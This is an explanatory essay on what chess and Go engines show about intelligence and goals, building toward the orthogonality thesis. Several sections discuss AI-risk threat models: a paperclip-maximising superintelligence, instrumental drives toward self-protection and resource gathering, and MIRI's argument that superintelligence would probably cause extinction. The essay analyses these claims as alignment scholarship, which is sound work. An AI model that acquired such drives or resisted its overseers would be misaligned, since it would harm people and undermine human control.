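# What a Chess Computer's Strength Shows About Intelligence and Goals

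## How a chess computer chooses its moves, and three ways to be confused about a goal

A chess engine is a program that takes a chess position and returns a move. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and the best engines have been stronger than any human player for about two decades. According to the release notes for version 18 (2026) of Stockfish, a free engine that dominates computer tournaments, it is stronger than every human player even on old or low-end hardware.

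A chess engine works towards one result with superhuman skill, and it never calculates whether winning a board game matters. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) take this as evidence that a far more powerful machine could likewise serve a fixed goal that no human shares, without being confused about it. Their conclusion is part of the case for the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Some critics reply that a chess program has no goals. Others expect a general intelligence to examine its goal or to discover what is good, and others think that goals and intelligence grow together.

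Much of this dispute depends on what a chess program computes and where in the program there is anything like a goal. An optimiser is a system that searches possible actions for those that score high on some criterion, called its objective. A fixed-goal optimiser is one whose objective stays the same while the system learns or becomes more capable.

### Looking ahead and scoring the result

From most positions, a chess game is too long to calculate to the end. A classical engine therefore looks a limited number of moves ahead, scores each position where its search stops, and works backwards from those scores to choose a move.

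The numbers come from an evaluation function, a formula that estimates how good a position is for one side. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe the one that Stockfish used in 2016. Human experts had picked out the features that counted, among them the value of each piece, the mobility of the pieces, the pawn structure and the safety of the king. Each feature carried a weight, which the developers set partly by hand and partly by automatic tuning, and the evaluation was the weighted sum:

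v = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + w₃φ₃ + …

Here each φ is a feature of the position and each w is its weight. The formula is reliable only in quiet positions. If the search stopped just after a queen captured a pawn, the formula would show a gain of one pawn, even if the opponent could take the queen on the next move. Stockfish therefore ran a short extra search at the end of each line to settle captures and checks before applying the formula.

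The engine works backwards using a rule called minimax. It takes the highest value available at its own turns and the lowest at the opponent's, on the assumption that the opponent will find the reply that is worst for the engine. Suppose the engine has two moves, A and B, and the opponent has two replies to each. Positive scores favour the engine.

| Engine's move | Score after one reply | Score after the other reply | Guaranteed value |
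|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | +1 | +1 |
| B | −1 | −2 | −2 |

The engine plays A because A guarantees at least +1, while B guarantees only −2. The +3 does not affect the choice because a competent opponent will not allow it. A real engine repeats this step through many layers of moves and replies.

The same tree also shows how engines save work. Suppose the engine has finished with A and turns to B, and the first reply it examines scores −1. B can now be worth at most −1, while A guarantees +1, so the engine can drop B without examining the remaining reply. Programmers call this alpha-beta pruning, and it never changes the answer. Stockfish also used riskier shortcuts. One assumes that passing would be worse than any real move, which is usually true in chess but fails in certain endgames where a player would be better off passing but the rules don't allow it.

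The objective enters this design in two places. The rules of chess determine the value of a finished game, so a forced checkmate outranks everything else. Where the search stops before the end of the game, the evaluation function's score is used in place of that result. A safe king earns points only because safe kings tend to go with good results. The search procedure has no chess objective built in. With a different evaluation function, it would return whatever moves scored well on that function.

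Stockfish's developers have since replaced the formula while keeping the general design. In 2020 they added a neural network that assigns a value to each position, and the alpha-beta search uses that value as it used the old one. Version 16.1 (2024) removed the handcrafted evaluation altogether. A score of +1.0 traditionally meant an advantage worth about one pawn. According to Stockfish's documentation, it now means a 50% chance of winning, while 0.0 means equal chances for both sides with a draw almost certain. Stockfish has kept getting stronger throughout these changes. Version 19 (2026) gained up to 44 points over version 18 on the Elo scale, the standard rating of chess strength.

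### A network that learns from its own games

AlphaZero, which the AI company DeepMind introduced in 2017, chooses its moves differently. Its programmers gave it the rules of chess but no other knowledge of the game. Instead of the weighted formula, it uses a neural network that takes in a position and gives two outputs. One is a probability for each legal move, which is a rough guide to which moves deserve attention. The other is a single number, v, which estimates how the game will end.

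The network starts with random settings, so its first games are nonsense. AlphaZero plays both sides, and when a game is over the rules supply the outcome, z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the network to reduce a quantity that Silver and colleagues write as

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term grows when the predicted result differs from the actual one. The second grows when the network's move probabilities, p, differ from the moves that a full search favoured, π. The third discourages extreme settings in the network. After four hours of training, AlphaZero had overtaken the 2016 championship version of Stockfish, and after 700,000 training steps it played a 100-game match against that version without losing.

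During play, the network guides a search. AlphaZero simulates many continuations from the current position, at each step favouring moves with a high probability, a high average value so far, and few previous visits. It then plays the move it visited most often in the simulations. Because the network makes the search so selective, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second in chess, compared with 70 million for Stockfish.

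This search averages values, while minimax takes the worst case, but the two tend towards the same answer. Suppose that move A allows one reply worth 0.6 to AlphaZero and another worth 0.2. The search picks the opponent's moves to favour the opponent, so most simulations soon follow the second reply. If 90 out of 100 simulations follow it, the average for A is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.24, close to the minimax value of 0.2.

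AlphaZero's objective, the scoring of finished games as +1, 0 or −1, is easier to locate than Stockfish's. The network learned to value knights, pawns and king safety by predicting that score. Training changed the network at every step but never changed the scoring, so AlphaZero is a clear example of a fixed-goal optimiser. It is also narrow. The same learning procedure mastered chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, but with a separate network for each, and the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

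Silver and colleagues designed AlphaZero to maximise the expected outcome of a game, draws included. This differs slightly from maximising the chance of winning, which is how people often describe such programs. If a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, a certain draw has an expected outcome of 0, while a gamble that wins 40% of the time and loses 60% has an expected outcome of −0.2. AlphaZero would therefore choose the draw, while a program that counted only wins would gamble. In Go, the usual scoring rules out draws, so the two objectives lead to the same moves.

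### Final and instrumental goals

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes two kinds of goal that people conflate in everyday speech. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve something else. If a chess engine has goals at all, which some philosophers deny, its final goal is the result of the game, and winning the opponent's queen is instrumental. The difference is visible in play, where an engine will sacrifice its own queen whenever its search finds that doing so leads to a forced mate.

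Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, observes that an intelligent agent will routinely revise its subgoals as it learns more, but has a reason to keep its final goals the same. Something similar happened when AlphaZero trained on Go. Lovering and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, note that the program played standard human corner sequences for a period during self-play and later dropped them, presumably because it had found stronger moves. The value of a win stayed at +1 throughout training.

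Bostrom also uses "intelligence" in a narrow sense, to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. An agent can be very skilled in these ways and still pursue a goal that a fully reasonable person would reject. Someone who calls a chess engine intelligent in this sense is saying that it chooses good means to its goal, without judging whether the goal is worth pursuing.

### What "confused about its objective" could mean

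The claim that a chess engine is not confused about its objective can mean at least three things, and a system could be confused in one of these ways but not in the others.

One way to be confused about a goal is to have no definite or stable criterion for choosing. A chess engine would be confused in this way if it had two evaluation functions, one that rewards winning and one that rewards long games, and a faulty switch that flipped between them. It would build up a crushing attack and then let the attack dissolve. No single objective would explain the whole game, and an observer who assumed the engine was playing to win would keep failing to predict its moves.

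A system might instead have misread what its designers meant. Its criterion may then be clear and stable but wrong. For example, a developer who wants a program to teach students the best move in every position might train it only on wins and losses. The program would play very strongly but teach badly whenever it was far ahead, for reasons that AlphaGo illustrates below. "Misread" is a loose word for a program like AlphaZero, which receives a board position and no information about what its designers wanted. Any gap there is between what the developers wanted and what they wrote down. The word fits better with systems that take instructions in ordinary language.

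The third meaning is being mistaken about what is worth pursuing. A man who spends forty years collecting bottle caps may be wasting his life even if his aim is definite and stable and he knows exactly what his family thinks of it. Calling a machine confused in this sense assumes that some goals really are better than others and that the machine has missed this. Philosophers disagree about the first assumption.

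All of these confusions are about the criterion for success. An engine that overlooks a mate in six makes an ordinary error about the board. It misjudges where its moves lead, but its criterion stays the same. To tell an ordinary error from a confusion about the criterion, one has to judge the move by the objective the program actually has. This is harder than it sounds, because spectators tend to judge the move by their own objective.

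### AlphaGo's slack moves

AlphaGo, a predecessor of AlphaZero, beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one in 2016. In Go, two players place stones on a grid to surround territory, and the player with more points at the end wins. At move 167 of 211 in the second game against Lee, AlphaGo played a move that commentators called slack, meaning it gave up points for no visible return. The following year AlphaGo played Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, and won the first game by half a point (DeepMind, *Day 1*, 2017), the smallest margin the rules allow.

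AlphaGo maximises its probability of winning and ignores the size of the win, so it follows the path it rates most certain. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, gave this explanation after the Ke Jie game, as VentureBeat's *Google's AlphaGo barely beat the top Go player because it avoids risks* (2017) reports. It accounts for why the program can outplay a champion and then give back points, which can look as if it has lost track of what it is doing.

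As an invented example of the effect, suppose one move gives a 98% chance of winning by half a point and another gives a 90% chance of winning by 30 points. A loss with either move would be by 10 points.

| Move | Chance of winning | Expected margin |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 98% | 0.98 × 0.5 − 0.02 × 10 ≈ 0.3 points |
| Ambitious | 90% | 0.90 × 30 − 0.10 × 10 = 26 points |

The safe move is correct for a program that maximises the chance of winning. A program that maximises the expected margin correctly plays the ambitious move instead, because by that measure the safe move is a blunder that loses more than 25 points.

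Caution explains only part of the behaviour. Many slack moves come when the game is already decided and giving up points makes the win no safer. They occur because the objective does not favour one winning move over another. Lovering and colleagues found the same pattern in AlphaZero-type programs that play Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides. Hex has no margin of victory, so the waste shows up as extra moves. In one position where the program already had an unbreakable connection, it rated every available move above 0.99, and in 49 of 100 continuations it took longer to finish than it needed to. Nothing in its training rewarded a quicker win. An older Hex program, MoHex, finishes promptly because its programmers wrote in an instruction to do so.

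A program that passes over an immediate win may still have detected it, so the Hex researchers tested whether a program recognized a particular pattern in positions where using that pattern was the only way to win. They also concluded that moves like AlphaGo's 167th are not necessarily mistakes.

One half-point game is little evidence of how common slack play is, and AlphaGo is not public. Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2018), in *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go*, introduced a program that can aim for larger wins. The follow-up paper, *SAI* (2019), compares it with Leela Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaGo's successor. Two strong amateurs reviewed 20 wins by each program without knowing which program was which. They found no suboptimal moves in 18 of SAI's games, against 11 of Leela Zero's, though Leela Zero had won more often over the whole experiment. The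 samples are small and the opponent was weak, but as the explanation predicts, the program that aimed only to win won more games and gave away more points.

Another check is to change the objective and see how the play changes. Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues (2022), in *Leela Zero Score*, trained a version of Leela Zero on a small 9×9 board to predict the difference in points instead of the winner. It lost fourteen of fifteen games against a strong amateur, although it had held a clear advantage several times. In balanced positions it repeatedly tried for more points when a narrow win was available, and lost the game as a result. It lost partly because it was a weak player, since its training had stalled early. But Morandin and colleagues had warned of much the same overreaching, because when a search averages points, a small chance of an enormous win can outweigh a large chance of winning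 by half a point.

Developers can also mix the two objectives. KataGo, another Go program, maximises the sum of a value for winning and a smaller value for the score, as *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) explains. The score value flattens out for very large margins, so the program gains little by pursuing an unlikely rout. KataGo's developers wanted it to be more useful for analysing human games and for playing handicap games. In the invented example, with a win counted as +1 and a loss as −1, the safe move is worth 0.96 and the ambitious one 0.80. A bonus of b for each crushing win raises the ambitious move to 0.80 + 0.9b, which makes it the better choice once b passes about 0.18. The programmers choose b, and a program like AlphaGo would not arrive at it however much better it became at Go.

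AlphaGo's slack moves are therefore poor evidence that its criterion was unstable. A single objective, the probability of winning, explains both its fierce play early in a game and its careless-looking play at the end. Hassabis said its designers had aimed for this behaviour. SAI's developers wanted something else from a Go program, so they saw the same objective as a defect to repair. Margins of victory don't show whether winning at Go is worth pursuing.

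AlphaGo did make ordinary errors, and the fourth game against Lee, the one it lost, contains several. In *Wishful Thinking*, the Go programmer Anders Kierulf picks out moves 87 and 161, both of them threats that an opponent can easily refute. They lost points or threw away later opportunities when AlphaGo was behind. Unlike slack moves, which give up points the program does not need, these moves reduced its chances of winning, so they were bad by its own objective.

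In the fifth game AlphaGo let a group of its stones die, and onlookers wondered whether it had blundered again. In *Challenge Match*, DeepMind's commentary on the games, the professional player Fan checked the program's records and found that its estimated win rate had hardly changed. He thought the move foolish by the standards of a human looking for the best play, but concluded that AlphaGo "was not confused the way it had been in game 4". By "confused" he meant wrong about the position. A steady win rate cannot fully establish that AlphaGo was right about the position, because the rate is the program's own estimate and may be wrong along with the move. AlphaGo's estimate had passed 70% within ten moves of the sacrifice, and Lee resigned at move 280.

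## What strong play shows about the goal behind it

The argument from chess to machine goals reasons from how well a program plays to what skill requires. It has four steps:

1. A strong chess engine reliably steers games into won positions, against opponents who are trying to stop it.
2. Its choices must therefore track a definite criterion that separates won positions from the rest.
3. That criterion contains nothing about why winning matters.
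4. So great skill does not require a goal that humans share, or one that the system has examined and endorsed.

If steps 1 and 2 hold, a strong engine is not confused in the sense of lacking a definite and stable criterion. Steps 3 and 4 concern whether a system can be mistaken about what is worth pursuing. They show at most that the quality of the engine's moves does not depend on whether winning at chess is worthwhile, and they do not settle whether it is.

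None of the steps shows whether the criterion is the one the designers intended. If a programmer left out a minus sign and the engine played to lose, its criterion would be just as definite and stable. The programmer could find the mistake only by comparing the engine's play with what they had wanted.

### From results to a criterion

Spectators usually cannot predict a strong player's next move, since anyone who could do so reliably would be about as strong. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), pointed out that someone who cannot foresee any of Kasparov's moves against a weaker player can still be confident that Kasparov will win. Being confident of the outcome without knowing the moves makes sense only if something is selecting the moves because they lead to that outcome.

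Luck is not a plausible explanation for strong play. Suppose, for illustration, that a game contains 40 decisions and that one legal move in three keeps the win at each. A player choosing at random would keep the win throughout about once in 12 billion billion games. Stuart Russell observes in *Human Compatible* (2019) that any action is as good as any other for a machine without objectives, so the machine might as well be a random number generator.

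The second step requires only that the engine's choices vary with the prospects of winning. The criterion need not be a sentence stored in the program, and the engine need not want anything. *Chess bots do not have goals*, a reply to an argument by MIRI, denies that an engine is trying to win. Someone who takes that view can accept the first three steps, which mention only a criterion, and object to the fourth, which introduces a goal.

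Reading the program is enough to check the third step, because its scoring includes nothing about why winning matters. A programmer could write in a comment that chess is important or worthless, and the engine would play the same moves.

The fourth step refutes the claim that skill always requires an examined goal by giving one counterexample, a very skilful system whose goal is unexamined. It doesn't show that every kind of skill can do without examination. Everything that matters to a chess move is on the board, so thinking about the value of chess could not improve the move. But someone running a hospital may do the job better for having thought about what hospitals are for.

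The engine's designers also deliberately kept the objective separate from the search. In the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations, Benefits, and Possible Existential Threat of AI* (2020), Russell points out that decision theory, control theory and statistics all take the objective as given. An engineer designs a controller to minimise a cost function, but control theory doesn't specify what that function should be. Chess programs come from the same tradition. They show that people can build a skilful system with a detachable goal, but not that every skilful system must have one. Pinker, a psychologist who doubts most stories of AI catastrophe, agrees with Russell there that what you want and how to get it are logically independent questions.

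### What a rating measures

The evidence for the first step is usually a rating. The Elo system gives each player a number and predicts the score of player A against player B from the difference between their numbers:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A win counts as 1 point, a draw as half a point and a loss as 0. If A is rated 2800 and B 2400, the exponent is (2400 − 2800)/400 = −1, so E = 1/(1 + 0.1) ≈ 0.91, and A should score about 91 points over 100 games. That could mean 91 wins and 9 losses, or 82 wins and 18 draws. The expected score is the same in both cases. Equal ratings give 0.5, and a gap of 800 points gives the stronger player 0.99. Stockfish gained 44 points between versions 18 and 19, which gives the newer version an expected score of about 0.56 against the older one.

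After each game, the system changes a player's rating by a fixed multiple of the actual score minus the expected score. With a multiple of 10, A gains 0.9 points by beating B and drops 9.1 by losing. Only the score enters the calculation, so two players with the same results against the same opponents get the same rating, even if one plays for prize money and the other for love of the game.

A rating therefore measures success at one objective, which the scoring rule determines. If organisers counted losses as wins and wins as losses, A's expected score against B would fall from 0.91 to 0.09 without any change in how either played, and the order of the rating list would reverse. Russell similarly defines intelligence in machines as the extent to which a machine's actions can be expected to achieve its objectives. By that definition, nobody can say how well a system is doing without specifying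 the objective.

An observer can also learn more about a player's goal from a high rating than from a low one. A player rated 400 points above everyone else is almost certainly choosing moves that win, but one rated 400 points below everyone else may be a beginner, or may be moving at random, letting a child win, or trying to lose. We can infer a player's criterion for choosing moves from its results only when it plays well, and a system that was brilliant at some other objective could look incompetent on a chess rating list.

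### MIRI's use of Stockfish

MIRI's *The Problem*, which argues that superintelligence would probably cause human extinction, uses Stockfish as an example of goal-oriented behaviour. MIRI defines this as persistently changing the world in ways that bring about a specific long-term outcome. The definition does not require human-like desires or emotions.

MIRI identifies three features of Stockfish's play. The program never drops its goal, and nothing an opponent does will make it go easy out of fairness or mercy. It is very flexible about tactics and immediately switches to another plan when an opponent disrupts one. It also anticipates obstacles and opportunities many moves before they arise.

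Stockfish is flexible because it doesn't commit to a plan. After each of its opponent's moves, it searches again from the current position, scoring lines by the same criterion as before. If the opponent has blocked an attack, the lines that relied on it score lower and another line scores highest.

Engines do not "plan" the way people do. In the 2020 conversation, Russell said that a human player reasons backwards from an intermediate goal, such as trapping the opponent's queen, to find moves that would achieve it, and that no chess or Go program does this. Engines get their foresight by searching forwards. A minimax search assumes that the opponent will find the best reply, so it does not rate a move more highly for being deceptive. MIRI also credits Stockfish with "brilliant feints", but what looks like a feint is usually a move whose benefit lies deeper in the tree than the spectator has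 looked.

The persistence is the most striking of the three features but the weakest as evidence about other machines. Stockfish has a single criterion and no other to switch to. An opponent can influence it only by moving pieces, which can't convey a plea for mercy. Its record shows how a search behaves under those conditions. A system that could understand a plea, and that had other aims to weigh against winning, might behave differently.

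MIRI has a separate argument for expecting such systems to be persistent. Long projects keep running into obstacles, so finishing one takes both skill at getting around them and a disposition to keep going. On this view, solving problems over a long period is essentially the same as behaving in a goal-oriented way, so AI will become more goal-oriented as it gets better at long tasks. MIRI grants that being goal-oriented is not enough for superintelligence, since Stockfish is goal-oriented but not superintelligent, but considers it very close to necessary. The prediction that AI will become more goal-oriented depends on the argument about long tasks. Stockfish supports it only by showing that a machine can behave this way with no feelings about the result.

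### Playing to lose

If a chess engine's skill really is separate from its objective, it should be possible to reverse the objective and keep the skill. In the earlier two-move example, minimax chose A. Negating every value gives this tree:

| Engine's move | Score after one reply | Score after the other reply | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | −1 | −3 |
| B | +1 | +2 | +1 |

The same procedure now picks B, which guarantees +1 where A guarantees only −3. Most engines already contain this reversal, because programmers usually write one routine for both players and flip the sign of the score each time the turn passes. This works because whatever is good for one player is equally bad for the other.

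Negating the whole tree reverses the opponent's objective too, so both players are now trying to lose, which makes losing hard. If only the engine's objective is reversed, the opponent still plays to win, and this helps the engine lose. With the original numbers, the opponent would answer B with the reply that leaves the engine at −2, which is the result the engine is playing for.

Programmers have built engines of this easier kind, partly as a joke. Worstfish, which Tom Murphy included in his *30 Weird Chess Algorithms* (2019), has Stockfish score the legal moves and then plays the worst one. Against a competent opponent, its results would be much like those of a program that moves at random, since both would lose almost every game. Against very weak players, the random program would sometimes win, while Worstfish would still lose nearly every time. A program's results show that it is pursuing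 a goal only when something works against that goal.

The harder task exists as a game, called losing chess, suicide chess or antichess. A player wins by getting rid of all their pieces, and must capture whenever they can. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Losing Chess*, the game has no castling, check or checkmate, so the king is just another piece to give away. Because captures are forced, a player can make an unwilling opponent take pieces, while the opponent tries to do the same.

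Computers have solved this game from its starting position. In *Losing Chess*, Mark Watkins announced a completed proof that White wins by opening with 1. e3, which moves the pawn in front of the king one square. Black has 20 possible replies, and the proof needs a winning answer to each. Watkins started work on the problem in late 2011. By the summer of 2014 he had solved 18 of the replies, building partly on earlier work by Ben Nye and others. The last two were solved in February 2015 and October 2016.

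His program used a method called proof-number search, which needs no evaluation function. It checks only whether a position is a proven win, and it searches where a proof looks easiest. To prove that White wins, the program must find one winning move whenever it is White's turn and an answer to every possible reply whenever it is Black's. Suppose White has two candidate moves, one that leaves Black five untested replies and another that leaves two. A proof through the first move needs at least five more results and a proof through the second needs at least two, so the program explores the second. Forced captures suit this method because they often leave a player with only one or two legal moves.

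The program also relied on tables of solved endings. Watkins's project page, *Losing Chess*, records errors in five of the tables used in one version of the proof. The errors affected most of that proof's files, and he posted a revised version. The tables were wrong about which positions are won, and people could tell because the definition of a win was never in doubt.

A later computation strengthened the result. *Antichess*, a post on the chess site Lichess, reports that White can win in under 80 moves against any defence, even under the rule that allows a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. Stockfish was originally built to win at ordinary chess. A comment under the post welcomes the work as a demonstration of how versions of Stockfish adapted to chess variants can guide the construction of such solutions, in this case for a game that a player wins by losing every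 piece.

Losing chess differs from ordinary chess in its rules about captures and the king, as well as in its objective. Programmers cannot get a good losing-chess engine just by negating Stockfish's evaluation, because much of what makes a chess position good, such as a safe king, is irrelevant in losing chess, and giving a piece away works only if the opponent has to take it. They can reuse the search, but the knowledge about which positions are promising has to be written or learned again. Skill in these programs is therefore only partly independent of the goal.

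In *Human Compatible*, Russell uses chess to discuss David Hume's argument that moral imperatives cannot be deduced from natural facts. He writes that nobody could perceive the goal of checkmate in the design of a chessboard and its pieces, because the same board and pieces also serve for suicide chess and for many games that no one has yet invented. Immediately afterwards, he introduces the orthogonality thesis as another form of the same idea. People sometimes retell the example as the claim that chess and suicide chess share their rules but have opposite goals, but Russell refers only to the shared board and pieces.

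The example supports Russell's point that an observer cannot learn a goal by inspecting the equipment. It is less helpful against someone who believes there are moral facts as well as physical ones, since that person never expected to find moral facts by inspecting a chess set. A chess player learns the goal from the rules, which the board does not display either.

### Predicting human moves

Developers can also change the objective without reversing it. Maia, a chess program that McIlroy-Young and colleagues introduced in 2020, learned to predict human players' moves. It uses the same kind of neural network as AlphaZero, but its training pulls the move probabilities towards the moves people played instead of those a search favoured.

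The two targets differ whenever people tend to make mistakes. For example, most club players might overlook a checkmate in three moves because they are busy recapturing a pawn. Stockfish would play the mate. A version of Maia that predicts club players should recapture the pawn, and finding the mate would count as an error. A spectator who assumed that Maia was playing to win would call the recapture a blunder, just as some spectators misjudged AlphaGo by assuming that it was playing for points.

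Maia plays sensible chess and wins games, although its criterion does not include winning. The people it learned from were mostly trying to win, so a good prediction of their moves is usually a reasonable move. The second step of the inference therefore needs a small correction. Competent play shows that a program's choices track either winning itself or something that usually coincides with winning in the positions the program meets.

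### Can a machine win without wanting checkmate?

Rob Bensinger and Alexander Kruel argued about this gap in 2013. Bensinger, who later worked for MIRI, had published an essay about a genie that understands its instructions perfectly but doesn't care what its master meant. Kruel, a self-described layman and a critic of such arguments, replied that goals and capabilities are intrinsically tied together. He asked how a chess computer could beat humans without having checkmate as its terminal, or final, goal.

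Kruel argued that a system needs a coherent and specific goal to work at all, because it uses that goal to decide which actions are useful and to judge whether a change to itself is an improvement. If the goal is too vague for the system to distinguish success from failure, the system should fail to function. He thought skill at chess was easier to formalise than skill at mathematics because, although both have unambiguous rules, only chess has a clear definition of winning.

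Kruel then used this point to argue against the fear of runaway AI. MIRI and others expected an advanced system to protect itself and gather resources whatever its goal was. He answered that these drives are vague, more like "being better at mathematics than Terence Tao" than like winning at chess. Someone would have to specify each of them, which would be as hard as specifying any other goal. He compared the feared machine to a self-driving car that protects itself perfectly in a crash yet somehow runs over as many people as possible.

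Bensinger replied that humans can win at chess even though winning is not their terminal goal and evolution did not design them for chess. He saw no reason to expect a superintelligent machine's intelligence to generalise less easily than a human's. On the drives, he argued that complex behaviour can follow from a simple starting point. Nobody would have to program in a desire for resources if almost any ambitious goal gave the system a reason to acquire them.

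The two also meant different things by "goal". Bensinger used the word for whatever outcome a system tends to produce, so for him a vague goal was hardly possible. Another participant objected that volcanoes and protons would then have goals too. Bensinger conceded this in principle, but said that in practice a system cannot steer towards an unlikely outcome in many different environments unless it keeps track of its surroundings, which volcanoes don't do.

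Kruel was right that something in a strong player has to distinguish checkmate from other positions. A person who had never learned what checkmate is could not aim for it. In mathematics, programs that check formal proofs now provide a similarly clear test, at least for the narrower task of proving a stated theorem. But he assumed in his question that the criterion guiding the moves must also be the system's final goal, and Bensinger's example shows that it need not be. A professional who plays for prize money adopts checkmate as an instrumental goal for a few hours and pursues it as hard as anyone.

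Strong play can show that a player is trying to win, but not why. Someone who loves winning and someone who needs the money may play the same moves for years, until winning stops serving the goal of making money. A chess hustler might deliberately lose a game for $10 so that the opponent agrees to play the next one for $100, and then win that one. The hustler has scored one out of two, which an Elo calculation would treat as even play, and is $90 richer. An observer who saw only the board would mistake the deliberate loss for a real one.

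Anyone can read Stockfish's code and confirm that it has no higher goal than the result of the game. The evidence that an engine's objective is fixed and final comes from how it was built, and its playing strength adds little. A general system that played equally well would not provide the same evidence.

Bensinger's reply also gives some support to orthogonality. If chess skill can serve a love of the game, a need for money or a wish to impress someone, then even in humans skill is not tied to one final goal. But this also makes skilful behaviour a poor guide to a system's final goal.

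General-purpose language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, are in the same position as Bensinger's human players. They learned to predict text of every kind before developers trained them further to be useful. Chess was a tiny part of that training, but they can still play it. In August 2025 Kaggle, a Google-owned platform for machine-learning competitions, held a chess tournament for such models. OpenAI's o3 won, beating xAI's Grok 4 by four games to none in the final. A model that can run other software can also start Stockfish and copy its moves. It would then play far better than any human, and the engine's objective would serve whatever purpose led the model to start it.

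A user can ask the same model to play to win, to lose believably to a seven-year-old, or to switch to antichess. The model tries to win only for as long as it is asked to. Its moves may show which request it is following, but very little about why it follows requests.

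## The general case that any level of intelligence can serve almost any goal

A chess engine needs no knowledge of people, money or physics, so a critic can accept the inference from chess and still hold that a mind able to run a company or invent a new material would have to want something sensible. The general arguments for the orthogonality thesis are meant to cover such minds too. Their usual example is the paperclip maximiser, an imagined superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human at nearly all cognitive tasks) whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible.

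### Bostrom's thesis and its exceptions

When Bostrom stated the thesis in 2012, he pictured a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other. He argued that more or less any point on the graph represents a possible agent. His examples of possible goals include counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and calculating the digits of pi forever.

The words "more or less" leave room for exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal. A system that can rewrite itself and urgently wants to be stupid will not stay intelligent for long.

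Bostrom's Oxford colleague Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), calls the thesis false if taken literally. One of his counterexamples is an agent that wants to impress people who want it to be much less efficient. He also excludes goals that are too unwieldy to use, such as one that would fill five planets if written out or one that would take 20 years to consult. He defends the narrower claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, as long as the goal is of manageable complexity and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence.

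Other goals cause trouble because there is no best way to pursue them. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives an example that amounts to a button that an agent can usefully press only once. An agent that first presses it on day t receives a reward of 1 − 1/t, and one that never presses it receives nothing.

| Day of first press | Reward |
|---|---|
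| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.99 |
| Never | 0 |

If an agent's reward for pressing a button on day t is 1 − 1/t, waiting another day always increases the reward, but never pressing earns nothing. No policy is therefore optimal, however intelligent the agent is. The problem disappears if the agent will settle for a reward of 0.99, or if later rewards are discounted. For example, if the reward shrinks by a further 10% each day, to (1 − 1/t) × 0.9ᵗ, the best day to press is the fourth. A paperclip maximiser with endless time and resources might face the same problem, since building another factory first could always mean more paperclips later. A deadline would fix that. None of these exceptions rules out an agent that is extremely good at making paperclips.

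### Why the thesis does not depend on Hume's theory of motivation

One objection to the thesis is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would form true beliefs about what is good, and that those beliefs would necessarily motivate it. This objection fails if the philosopher David Hume was right that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire.

Many philosophers reject Hume's theory, and Bostrom did not want to rely on it. Even if some beliefs motivate people without any help from desire, an agent might have a standing desire strong enough to override them, as when a smoker believes she should stop, feels some pull to stop, and still lights another cigarette. A very intelligent agent might also never acquire the motivating beliefs. Or engineers might build an optimiser in which nothing works like a human belief or desire, so that a theory of human motivation would not apply to it.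 Bostrom doesn't show that a superintelligence would be like any of these, but a critic who has refuted Hume's theory still has to rule out all three.

Bostrom's argument also depends partly on his narrow definition of "intelligence", which leaves out whether a goal is worth pursuing. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the usual way unless they fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on any other day. Parfit considered this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could plan his week flawlessly either way. A critic who defines "intelligence" to include good judgement about goals can make the thesis false by definition. Bostrom chose the narrower sense because it is more useful for predicting what a system will do, and a machine that plans better than any government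 could be dangerous whatever people call its ability.

### The weak form and the strong form

Bostrom's claim is about what is possible. Yudkowsky's article *Orthogonality Thesis*, written for Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, distinguishes it from a stronger claim. In the weak form, an agent that skilfully pursues paperclips is possible because a mind can work out how to make them. In the strong form, such an agent also needs no extra complexity, inefficiency or blind spot, and the only difficulty for its thinking is working out how to get a lot of paperclips.

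The weak form can be true even if the strong form is false. Suppose a paperclip maximiser could stay devoted to paperclips only if part of it blocked every thought about whether paperclips were worth making. Such an agent would be possible, so the weak form would be true. But if blocking those thoughts also made it a worse engineer, the strong form would be false, and a rival with a more sensible goal could outthink it.

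Some goals are hard for anyone to achieve. Nobody could make the number of apples on a table both even and odd, whatever the reward. The strong form allows for difficulty in the task itself, but not for special difficulty in keeping a strange goal or in designing a successor that shares it. If agents had such difficulty with the goal of making paperclips but not with the goal of being kind, that would be evidence against the thesis. Yudkowsky defined the strong form this way so that it could turn out to be false.

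The strong form is about the thinking that an agent with a given goal would need. An engineer could accept it and still not know how to build that agent.

### The argument from payment

Yudkowsky's main argument for the strong form starts with people who have an ordinary reason to make paperclips:

1. Rich aliens offer a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many.
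2. To do so, they would ask how many paperclips a given plan would produce, and they would search for a plan with a high answer.
3. The payment gives them a reason to ask these questions and act on the answers, but neither question mentions it.
4. Another mind could therefore run the same calculation with the result wired directly to its actions, and make paperclips without being paid.

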